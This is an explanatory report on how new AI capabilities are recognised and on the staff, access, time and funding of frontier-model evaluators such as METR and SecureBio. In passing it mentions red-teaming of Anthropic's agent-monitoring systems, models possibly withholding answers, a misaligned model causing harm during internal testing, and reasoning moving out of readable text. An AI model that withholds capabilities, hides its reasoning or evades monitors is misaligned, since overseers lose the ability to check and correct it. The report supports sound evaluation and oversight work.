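# Who can recognise a new AI capability, and how much expert attention frontier models receive

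## What it takes to recognise a new AI capability

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers are the companies that train them, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Most frontier models are large language models, which are neural networks that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. Developers choose the data, the size of the network and the training method, but they do not program individual skills, so they have to test a model to find out what it can do. Developers, government institutes and a few independent organisations do this testing, which is usually called capability evaluation.

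A capability is something a model can do when given a competent prompt, the right tools and enough attempts, whether or not anyone has yet seen it do so. Models are likely to have capabilities that nobody knows about, because training on general text produces skills that nobody set out to teach. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, thought that researchers probably did not know the full range of tasks a language model could perform from a few examples. A model's performance also depends heavily on how the user words the prompt. Gwern, an independent writer who experimented with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, wrote that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". A good answer shows that the model can do the task, unless it was luck, but even after a hundred bad answers a different wording might still work.

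### Four jobs, and the case of GPT-3

People have to do four jobs before a new AI capability becomes widely known. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, further training or more computing time. Measurement turns a striking example into a rate, which takes many problems, a fixed procedure and a comparison such as a human baseline (the measured performance of people on the same task). Interpretation requires somebody who knows the field to explain what the score means there. Finally, other people have to believe the finding, including those who could act on it but have no time to check it. This work takes expert attention, the hours that qualified people spend testing a model and interpreting the results. The four jobs suit different people, so years can pass between one and the next.

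People got GPT-3 to work through arithmetic step by step a year and a half before this ability was measured. OpenAI announced the model in May 2020, and its paper reported that GPT-3 failed at most simple multiplication. Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* traces a workaround to July 2020. Some of the people who found it had access through OpenAI, and others were playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. The model usually got a problem wrong when a player just asked for the answer, but it could answer correctly if the player staged a conversation with a fictional character and had the character work through the problem one step at a time.

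In Gwern's toy explanation, a model that gets each of a problem's *n* steps right with probability *P* gets the whole problem right with probability *P*ⁿ. It would solve a five-step problem about 59% of the time if it were 90% accurate on each step, and about 95% of the time if it were 99% accurate. Breaking the problem up makes each step easier, and a small gain in accuracy per step produces a large gain on the whole problem. GPT-3 did not do this unprompted, Gwern guesses, because it had no working memory apart from the text it had already produced, and because people rarely show their working in the kind of text it had learned to imitate.

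Early users elicited abilities from GPT-3 without measuring them, and the weakness of this approach was apparent at the time. In *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one user described leading GPT-3 through the steps of adding up a list of numbers. A reader tried a similar question and got nonsense. The poster replied that finding the right prompts "was not trivial" and that he had almost quit several times. Another commenter worried that the most impressive examples would be those where it was hardest to see how much of the work the human was doing. This is a fair objection to any transcript, and only a controlled comparison can answer it.

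Researchers at Google published the comparison in January 2022. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested models on new problems preceded by eight examples with the working spelled out, and compared the results with those from examples that gave only answers. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the working more than doubled the largest models' scores. To find the cause of the gain, the researchers had the model print a row of dots in place of the working, or give its working after the answer. In both cases the gain disappeared. The gain also appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical working and did worse than with answer-only examples, so a researcher with access only to a small model would have concluded that the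 method was useless.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues dropped the examples and instead added one sentence, "Let's think step by step". They tested it on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The score on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. In November 2022, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* reported that a program searching through possible sentences had found a slightly better one.

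| What came with the question | MultiArith | GSM8K | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.7% | 10.4% | Kojima and colleagues |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% | Kojima and colleagues |
| A longer sentence of the same kind, found by software | 82.0% | 43.0% | *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* |
| Eight examples with the working spelled out | 93.0% | 48.7% | Kojima and colleagues |

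Nobody retrained the model between these rows, so the top row, though measured correctly, was a very poor estimate of what the model could do. The measured gain could also depend on the phrase used to extract the model's final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that test common sense, the model scored 12.7% without the step-by-step sentence when Kojima and colleagues used one extraction phrase, and 54.3% when they used another. With the sentence, it scored 54.8%, a gain of either 42.1 or 0.5 percentage points. On a second test of common sense, the sentence slightly lowered the score.

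Explaining a model's results has proved harder than measuring them. Wei and colleagues read the working behind 50 correct answers and found it sound in all but two. This suggested that the model was doing something like reasoning, but they left open whether the written steps produced the answers, and that is still unknown. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a study in which researchers removed half of the steps and the model's performance barely suffered. Failures are also hard to interpret. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its makers suspected the network's design or training. Google's larger PaLM later beat chance without the redesign they had proposed, which suggested that size was the explanation. But Gwern reports that better prompting takes GPT-3 itself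 above 70%. If so, GPT-3 already had the ability, and the experts were trying to explain a failure caused by the prompts.

Most people believed the trick worked only after results were published. According to Gwern, GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed it widely in 2020, and academic groups then repeatedly "rediscovered" it under names such as "scratchpad" and "chain-of-thought". The hobbyists who saw it first had game transcripts as evidence, and some of those reproduced badly, so it was not unreasonable to doubt them. In April 2026, the journalist Alex Reisner credited the players in an article in *The Atlantic* about how gamers on the message board 4chan had accidentally invented AI "reasoning".

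By then developers had made the trick part of how they build models, and training on step-by-step text was standard by 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering without any special prompt. According to *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* (2026), the ability seemed to many users to have arrived overnight. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, call such systems large reasoning models. Their developers combine reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward as the model practises, with a search for good answers while the model runs.

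Models may be starting to do less of their reasoning in written steps. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's new Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it do part of its reasoning outside the written sequence. If the report is right, outsiders will be able to read less of the model's reasoning. That makes it worth measuring how much models can do without any written steps, as does a 2026 paper by Woodruff and colleagues listed in Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*. According to its title, frontier models can solve three-minute problems half the time without written steps.

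### Who is placed to see what

A developer's own staff are the first to test a model, often while it is still in training, and they face few limits on how they test it. They can switch off its safeguards, train it further on a skill they suspect it has, and use as much computing time as the budget allows. However, they usually know more about programming than about virology, and their employer has a commercial interest in the model. Outsiders cannot check findings that the staff did not publish.

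Third-party evaluators are people or organisations outside a developer that test its models or review its safety claims. They see only what the developer lets them see. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK AI Security Institute published before taking its present name in February 2025, lists what the institute had found it needed: a version of the model that does not refuse requests, control over the safeguards, the ability to train the model further, and regular conversations with the engineers who know it best.

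Time matters as much as access. The institute's automated tests took a few days and gave little confidence that they had shown the model's best performance. Elicitation by hand took one to two weeks. The institute allowed several weeks for the most thorough work, in which specialists probe the model themselves or the institute runs an uplift study (an experiment that compares people working with a model to people without it). Few people do this work. Unlike a private evaluator, a government body can design tests around secret knowledge of real threats, but that secrecy also limits what it can tell anyone afterwards.

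Only specialists in a field can reliably tell a real advance from a well-worded commonplace. Most of them see only the released product, with its safeguards on, and only when their own research leaves them time. The shortage of specialists also makes tests harder to build. Beth Barnes founded METR, an organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. In a 2024 interview published by the podcaster Daniel Filan, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, she said that a test gets harder to build as the task becomes more specialised. Only a top machine-learning engineer can check a task that only top machine-learning engineers can do, and her team struggled with hacking tasks that none of its members understood.

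Heavy users make up for their lack of method with numbers, and the GPT-3 story is evidence in their favour. But there is also some evidence against relying on them. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, Barnes's team forecast how soon the public would get the model to do things the team had thought impossible. The public managed less of this than the team expected. Heavy users also see a model only once it is on sale, so any warning from them comes late.

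A victim of misuse learns of a capability later still. If an attacker uses a model to break into a company's network, the company has strong evidence that something worked, without having run a test. But it usually cannot tell which model the attacker used, or how much of the work the attacker did alone.

In the *TIME* article *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) argued that progress had moved to places where most people never look, although many headlines at the time claimed it had stalled. His best example was progress on a set of very hard science questions. In June 2023 the leading model barely beat chance on the hardest of them. In September 2024 o1 outscored human experts in the relevant fields, and in December OpenAI announced o3, which improved on that by another 10%. Few people noticed because few do graduate-level science, though people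 did notice that chatbots miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Many mainstream news sites did not mention o3 at all in the weeks after its announcement. Lovely worried that politicians judge AI by the same visible mistakes as everyone else.

The essay's main point has held up well, but *TIME* later removed a reference to a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers because, according to the correction notice, MIT had since retracted it. The public can be too slow to believe claims about AI, but readers who follow the field closely can also accept them too early.

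According to Axios' *The three realities of AI*, Andrej Karpathy, a former AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, complained in an April 2026 post on X that many people had formed a lasting opinion of AI from a single session with the free version of ChatGPT. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that ChatGPT's voice mode, which feels as if it should be the cleverest version, gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. Anyone who judged AI by talking to it was therefore judging a model about two years behind. Karpathy added that the most dramatic progress had come in fields such as programming, because a computer can check whether an answer is right, which suits reinforcement learning, and because business customers pay well for the results.

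Better access would narrow the gap Karpathy describes, at least for people who program, but it would do little for the one Lovely describes, because a person with no graduate-level questions sees no benefit from a model that can answer them. Karpathy is also an extreme case. He told a podcast that he spends 16 hours a day giving orders to AI agents. Axios cites an Anthropic finding that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. This fits his account, but it may also mean that the people who stay long enough to become experienced are those whose work already suited the models.

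### Warning, thresholds and "cannot rule out"

How much notice any of these observers get depends partly on whether abilities grow gradually or arrive at once. In their survey of emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and listed tasks on which scores stay near chance as models grow and then rise sharply. GPT-3, for instance, began to manage three-digit addition at 13 billion parameters. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied, in a passage that *Emergence* (2025) quotes, that the jumps came from "the researcher's choice of metric". If an answer has five digits and earns credit only when all five are right, then as the chance of getting each digit right climbs from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of a fully correct answer goes from 3% to 33% to 77%, so steady progress looks like a jump. Wei and colleagues had anticipated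 part of this argument, having found that a finer measure improved well before the scores did. But they also found jumps on classification tasks, where withholding partial credit could not be the explanation. Berti and colleagues conclude that smoother metrics remove some of the jumps and leave others. One sign of a real jump is that training runs which differ only in their random starting point split into two groups, one with the ability and one without. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about a given ability, an evaluator who gives marks for partial solutions can see progress towards it, which is why the AI Security Institute recommends such marks. If the jump is real, tests on smaller models provide no warning, and nobody learns of the ability until someone tests the large model properly.

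A warning is useful only if someone has decided how to respond to it. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon, that a developer or a law specifies in advance. When a model reaches it, extra safeguards or duties apply. The institute aimed to attach a set of tests to each threshold and to define beforehand which results would count as above it. That way, much of the interpretation happens before anyone has a release date to defend.

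Proving that a model has crossed a threshold is much easier than proving that it has not. To prove a crossing, an evaluator needs a convincing demonstration under realistic conditions, and has to make sure that nobody inflated the score by tuning the prompts on the test problems. To prove that a model falls short, the evaluator has to show that it would fail with any prompt, tool, extra training or budget that a determined user might try. Even for a single prompt, a hundred failures in a hundred independent attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of about 3%. At that rate, a user would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another hundred attempts.

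"Cannot rule out" means that the tests have not shown that a model crossed the threshold, but the evidence is too weak to exclude it. A model that came very close to the threshold can receive this verdict, and so can a model that evaluators had four days to examine with tests that were too easy. A reader who doesn't know how thoroughly the model was tested can therefore conclude little from the verdict. How a developer responds to it is a policy choice. A developer that treats "cannot rule out" as if the model had crossed the threshold will sometimes pay for safeguards it did not need, while one that waits for proof may get it only when someone is harmed.

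It is doubtful that evaluators can ever rule out many capabilities. The institute admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the ceiling of what a well-motivated user could achieve. METR's researchers, whose comparison of AI agents with human engineers Lovely cites, wrote that they had put limited effort into setting up the agents and expected much better results from better elicitation. Barnes told Filan that the field lacked good evidence of upper bounds on what models can do, though she said that no single trick had suddenly transformed GPT-4 and that each failed attempt by the public to improve a model is some evidence of its limits. She would be more reassured if a model could not learn a skill that the dangerous task plainly requires, such as recognising that a strategy has failed, even after training on examples. But she said that in most cases a model learns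 to do about as well as people when given a reasonably large set of examples.

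## How many people test frontier models, and with what time, access and money

It takes many people to try every prompt, tool and budget that a determined user might try, and few people outside the developers do this work. In March 2024 METR was the only safety-testing organisation that had partnered with leading AI companies, according to TIME. By autumn 2026 the field had grown to a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to an estimate by Andrew Freedman in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the field as a small number of government agencies and a small number of specialised private evaluators, many of which focus on particular risks.

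### Staff and pay

TIME reported that METR had 20 employees in March 2024, and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* called it a 30-person nonprofit in April 2026. Business Insider reported around 35 employees that July after visiting its Berkeley office, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. In October, CNBC reported fewer than 50 full-time staff, citing METR's website. Some of the organisations marked "not found" in the table may well publish a number.

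| Organisation | What it tests or does | Staff | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | How well models carry out long tasks on their own | 20 | March 2024 | TIME |
| METR | | 30 | April 2026 | The Indian Express |
| METR | | about 35 | July 2026 | Business Standard |
| METR | | fewer than 50, full-time | October 2026 | CNBC |
| Vals AI (for profit) | Tasks from particular industries | about 30, up from 8 in the same year | October 2026 | CNBC |
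| Apollo Research | Deceptive behaviour | not found | | |
| Transluce | Model behaviour, and tools for inspecting it | not found | | |
| SecureBio | Biology | not found | | |
| Irregular | Hacking | not found | | |
| Epoch AI | Mathematics and general trends | not found | | |
| ARC Prize | Puzzles that people find easy | not found | | |
| UK AI Security Institute | Severe risks, for the British government | not found | | |
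| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Security risks, for the American government | not found | | |
| EU AI Office, safety unit | Risks covered by the EU's AI Act | not found | | |
| Leading developers | Train the models and test their own | thousands | October 2026 | CNBC |

Three dozen organisations, each as large as METR was in July, would employ about 1,300 people. This estimate is crude because many evaluators are probably smaller than METR and the government institutes may be larger. That same month, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter warning that AI might already be advancing faster than people could control it. The number of signatories comes from 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Business Insider article.

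Most of a developer's thousands of employees do not test models, but if only one in twenty employees at a 3,000-person company did, it would have 150 testers, about four times METR's whole staff. Developers are also growing. In March 2026, OpenAI planned to double its workforce, according to thezvi's *AI #161 Part 1*. Adding up the evaluators' staff would count some expertise twice, because METR partners with the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU AI Office, and both rely partly on METR's people.

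METR's staff grew from 20 to 35 in about 28 months. At a steady rate, it would double in nearly three years (28 × ln 2 / ln(35/20) ≈ 35 months). Even if METR had 49 full-time employees by October, the doubling time would be about two years. Business Standard reports METR's finding that the length of task AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months over six years. Evaluators need people to build longer tasks and check the results, but they can automate much of the testing, so they don't need to double their staff each time task length doubles. The field has also grown faster than METR, because many of the other evaluators are new.

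METR has been raising its pay offers. In 2024 it advertised $158,000 to $365,000 for a research scientist. In December 2025 its *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* offered $250,000 to $450,000, along with a $21,000 referral bonus, and by March its *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) offered $285,548 to $503,116. The job titles differ, so the ranges are not strictly comparable, but the top of the range rose by 38% in roughly two years. METR's careers page calls its base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", although a nonprofit, unlike a developer, has no shares to offer on top of the salary.

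A single project can take up much of METR's small staff. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven contributors to METR's November update on publicly available models, between a fifth and a third of the organisation. Other projects involve only one or two people. According to METR's *Updates*, one employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In the autumn, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI.

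### Who runs the tests in system cards

System cards are the documents in which developers report a model's test results and safeguards at release. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented in 2026 at ICML, one of the main academic conferences on machine learning, listed every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and traced each one to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. It found 519 evaluations, of which 68% were internal. About 166 came from outside, or slightly more than two per system card.

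The same few outside evaluators appeared in the system cards of different developers, and some had received money from developers they were helping to evaluate. The rest of their funding came largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The study found that this funding was significantly more concentrated than it would have been if allocated at random. If one of these funders changed its priorities, several evaluators could lose money at once, and several developers could lose some of their outside testing.

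The 68% figure is a share of citations and a poor guide to the share of expert attention, because an automated quiz that ran overnight and a study that occupied specialists for weeks each count as one evaluation. The count also omits any outside test that developers did not cite in their system cards. The study's map of funders likewise includes only what evaluators and funders chose to disclose.

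System cards also leave out most of what happens after release, when anyone can test a model. EvalEval's *A reporting layer*, a public database of benchmark scores, contains 134,652 distinct results, 92% of them reported by third parties. This is compatible with the ICML study, because nobody needs permission to run a public test on a model that is already on sale. Many of those results are hard to check because 78% omit at least one detail of the set-up, most often the length of output the model was allowed. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, another ICML paper, examined 186 developers' release reports and 248 third-party sources on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental costs, and found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial. Outsiders therefore do a large part of the testing overall, but much less of the testing that could affect a decision to release.

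### Days instead of weeks

Outside testers often have very little time to test a model before release. In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. He expected this to get worse.

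SecureBio's assessment of Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, is one of the better documented cases. SecureBio disclosed under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days. It reported that it reduced the scope of its assessment to fit and then received four. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Four days is enough for automated tests but too short for manual elicitation, by the UK AI Security Institute's earlier estimates.

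The institute itself has had to work faster than those estimates. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that it and Apollo Research each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They say that some recent evaluations ran longer, but that outsiders still generally get "days rather than weeks".

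Limits on requests to the model can further reduce what testers can do in the time they have. Axios reports that researchers often share a single endpoint (the address to which their software sends requests) with other testers, and that the developer limits how many requests it accepts. They soon reach the limit and cannot run large or thorough evaluations before the model is released. This most restricts the tests that resemble real use, because a test in which an agent works for hours needs far more requests than a quiz.

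An evaluator can prepare things like the questions and the grading software in advance, but some problems appear only once testing starts. If a model fails because it uses a tool incorrectly, somebody has to notice, fix the tool and run the test again. Charnock and colleagues list this kind of debugging, along with designing tests for the particular model, among the main benefits of a longer testing period. They also note the drawbacks for the developer, which has to assign staff to supervise the evaluators and may have to delay a release.

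Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks the period just before release is the wrong time to focus on. In a post quoted by Axios, he argued that a clever model with bad aims would already cause harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, giving evaluators another two weeks before release would help with misuse by customers but would come too late to prevent accidents inside the company.

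### What an evaluator can miss at each level of access

People use "access" for several different things. Charnock and colleagues separate what an evaluator can do with a model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluation lasts. They propose three levels, AL1, AL2 and AL3, with deeper access to the model and fuller information at each higher level.

An evaluator who can't test a model before release has the same access as any customer, and the product's usage limits may not allow enough attempts for a reliable result.

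AL1 gives the evaluator black-box access and minimal information. Black-box access means sending the model requests and reading its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. That reasoning helps to distinguish a model that cannot answer a question from one that is withholding the answer. The developer can also provide a version that does not refuse requests and can switch off the filters around it. But an evaluator who can only collect answers will tend to miss rare successes. If a model answers a question correctly once in a thousand attempts, a hundred attempts would produce no correct answer about 90% of the time.

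AL2 adds grey-box access, which is a limited view of the model's internals, and substantial information. An evaluator may see the model's log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. For a short answer with one correct wording, these would show the one-in-a-thousand chance without thousands of attempts. They help much less with a long task that can be completed in many ways, because nobody can list all the ways and add up their probabilities. The additional information may be more useful for such tasks, because an evaluator who knows how the developer tested the model, and whether those tests included a version with extra training, can look for what the tests left out.

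AL3 gives evaluators white-box access and comprehensive information. They can examine the signals inside the network as it works, calculate how changes to the network would change its output, and train the model further, which can expose abilities that prompts had not brought out. METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, could not train GPT-4 further when it examined the model before its release in 2023. It also never received the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgment would require both further training and the final version, so ARC Evals' failure to find dangerous abilities was weak evidence that GPT-4 had none.

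Even an AL3 evaluator can miss a capability because they lack time or specialist knowledge. An evaluator may also have full access to a model without seeing how the developer's own staff use it. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems, where a model may have better tools and a larger budget.

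More access can also reduce false alarms, because an evaluator with time to repeat a test and information about how the model works is less likely to mistake a fluke for a dangerous ability.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability and AL3 for step changes, or for cases where the decision to release depends on the result. They think these levels match three phrases in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers should give evaluators "appropriate" access, a term the code does not define. But someone has to judge how large the jump is before the outside evaluation starts, and in practice this would be the developer, using its own tests. If those tests missed something, the model would look like a minor update and the outside evaluators would get AL1, the level at which they are also most likely to miss it.

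Developers have reasons for limiting evaluators' access. Outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and structure. A version without refusals could help a malicious evaluator carry out a cyberattack, and an evaluator who works for several developers may carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues think that measures already used in other industries, such as temporary accounts and rooms where visitors read documents on site, could probably handle most of these risks. Attackers also target evaluators. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models and had later probed its systems. METR believed that they reached nothing sensitive, but the theft of a key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been much more serious.

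### The dispute over people, money and access

Barnes told Business Insider that a lack of talent, rather than money, was holding METR back. According to 金融界's account of the interview, she said METR had been able to raise the money it needed but would ideally be many times larger.

METR's finances support her. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main areas of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. In August 2026 it announced around $71 million of commitments over the previous six months, nearly five times the combined amount for those three areas. At the top of its advertised salary range, $71 million would pay 141 people for a year, four times the staff it had in July. That calculation ignores the cost of computing, and the commitments may cover several years.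 Even so, a shortage of money seems unlikely to be what stops METR from hiring. Its rising pay offers are also consistent with an employer that has money and cannot find enough people.

But an evaluator can grow quickly. Vals AI nearly quadrupled its staff within 2026. It tests how well models do industry-specific work, which may require more common skills than METR's research does. How scarce talent is depends partly on whom an organisation is willing to hire and what it wants them to do. In 2024 Barnes told TIME that METR had chosen to test whether models can act on their own partly because this requires less specialised expertise than biosecurity does, so evaluators in biology presumably have fewer candidates to choose from.

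Much of METR's hiring pool works for the companies it evaluates. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* reports that METR recently hired Joe Benton from Anthropic and Josh Engels from Google DeepMind. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies. METR has disclosed that some staff on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, it weighs such ties against the skills it needs. Hiring only people without ties would presumably worsen the shortage of qualified staff.

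Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money." Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient.

Donors' budgets for AI safety as a whole have been growing very fast. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists $400 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in 2025 and expects $1 billion in 2026. Over the same period, it expects Longview Philanthropy to go from $60 million to $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million. The bulletin warns that it may count some money twice, and only part of the total goes to evaluation, but evaluators do seem to be getting some of it. Epoch AI's *Funders* records $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, compared with $8.5 million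 in April 2025. FAR.AI, a research organisation, announced that it had obtained commitments of over $30 million during 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

These totals give little information about small evaluators or how long the money lasts. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that all of them relied on temporary resources, such as research grants and free credits from AI providers. Some produced high-quality work, but when a grant ends, the team can no longer keep evaluating a model as it is updated, and the team's experience is scattered.

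Some tests are also too expensive for a small grant. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a well-known hacking test, which would be based on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp would have to buy information about each flaw for $50,000 to $100,000, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not counting the cost of running models. In its 2025 call for evaluation projects, Open Philanthropy expected typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million, so a test like this could use up a whole grant.

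Venkatasubramanian also asked whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavourable report. Frontier companies currently choose and pay for their own evaluations, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), and the ICML study found that developers also funded some of the outside tests. METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. It has disclosed that this, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to keep relations "cordial". Even an evaluator with plenty of donations depends on developers for access to unreleased models, which donations cannot buy.

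METR used to put more weight on access. In a 2024 forum discussion, a METR staff member wrote that developers' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's own capacity or expertise, but acknowledged that METR could not promise to test every leading developer's models at short notice. In 2025 Open Philanthropy named three main problems for capability evaluation: inadequate tests, immature science and restricted access for third parties. As a funder, it had a reason not to name a shortage of funders, but it was offering money at the time and evidently did not expect money alone to solve these problems.

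Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing periods, limited access and expensive tests all seem to result from developers giving access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

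SecureBio's four-day limit supports Chan's argument. Five people working for 20 business days do 100 person-days of work. Doing that in four days would take 25 people, and even they could not do the same job, because the result of one test often determines what to try next. If they shared a connection with a cap on requests, most of them would spend the time waiting. In these conditions, more staff or money does little good until the developer grants more time and a better connection.

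METR has gained more access to models since 2024. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Later in the year, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). That is nearly a year of work for one person, on one report about one company. An organisation with around 35 employees cannot do this at every developer for every important model. It makes sense, then, that METR complained more about access when it had little and complains more about staff now. SecureBio's experience suggests that access is still the tighter limit for other evaluators.

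## Virology, where the forecast came after the fact

In virology, the need to recruit experts delayed discovery, not a lack of access to models. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first model to outscore the typical expert on practical laboratory problems. An outsider with the right questions could have found this out that year, but nobody published the comparison until April 2025. Somebody first had to persuade dozens of virologists to write the questions and others to take the test.

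### A test written by virologists

SecureBio, the nonprofit that later got four days to assess Astra, built the Virology Capabilities Test with researchers from the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC, according to the OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025). Each question describes a laboratory experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. People mostly learn to answer such questions by working in a laboratory and talking to colleagues. Researchers call this know-how tacit knowledge, and it rarely gets into textbooks.

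Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. They had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and nearly six years on average. SecureBio recruited many of them at a conference because the project was hard to explain in an email. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio removed any that a non-expert could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. They cover standard methods that laboratories use for beneficial research, and SecureBio excluded the material it judged most hazardous.

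For the human baseline, virologists answered only questions in areas where they had said they were strong. About three dozen took part, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, and they averaged 22.1%.

| Who answered | Score | Percentile among virologists on the same questions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialities | 22.1% | | SecureBio |
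| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75th | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81st | SecureBio |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94th | SecureBio |
| Novices using language models, 2026 | 28% | | Hindustan Times |
| Latest models on their own, 2026 | 55% to 61% | | Hindustan Times |

A score of 22% looks very low for people answering questions about their own speciality. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual experts matched that consensus less often than SecureBio had expected. SecureBio attributes the models' lead to their having absorbed scattered advice from papers, forums and patents, so that asking one is a little like asking hundreds of specialists at once. The key may also be wrong in places, because SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently gave a different answer. The test understates the models' lead if they were right on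 those questions, and overstates it if models and reviewers share some popular mistakes on others.

The result holds over repeated runs. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models ten times each on eight biology tests. On the virology questions without images, o3 scored about twice as high as the virologists, and the best score more than quadrupled across models released between November 2022 and April 2025.

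A test like this also lets developers reuse expert attention, because the virologists wrote their questions once and developers can put them to every new model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which a developer published in November, still compares the developer's model with virologists in this way. It used the 107 questions without images from a 279-question edition of the test, and experts averaged 21.1% on those. The different selection makes its scores hard to compare exactly with those from 2025.

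### What the experts expected

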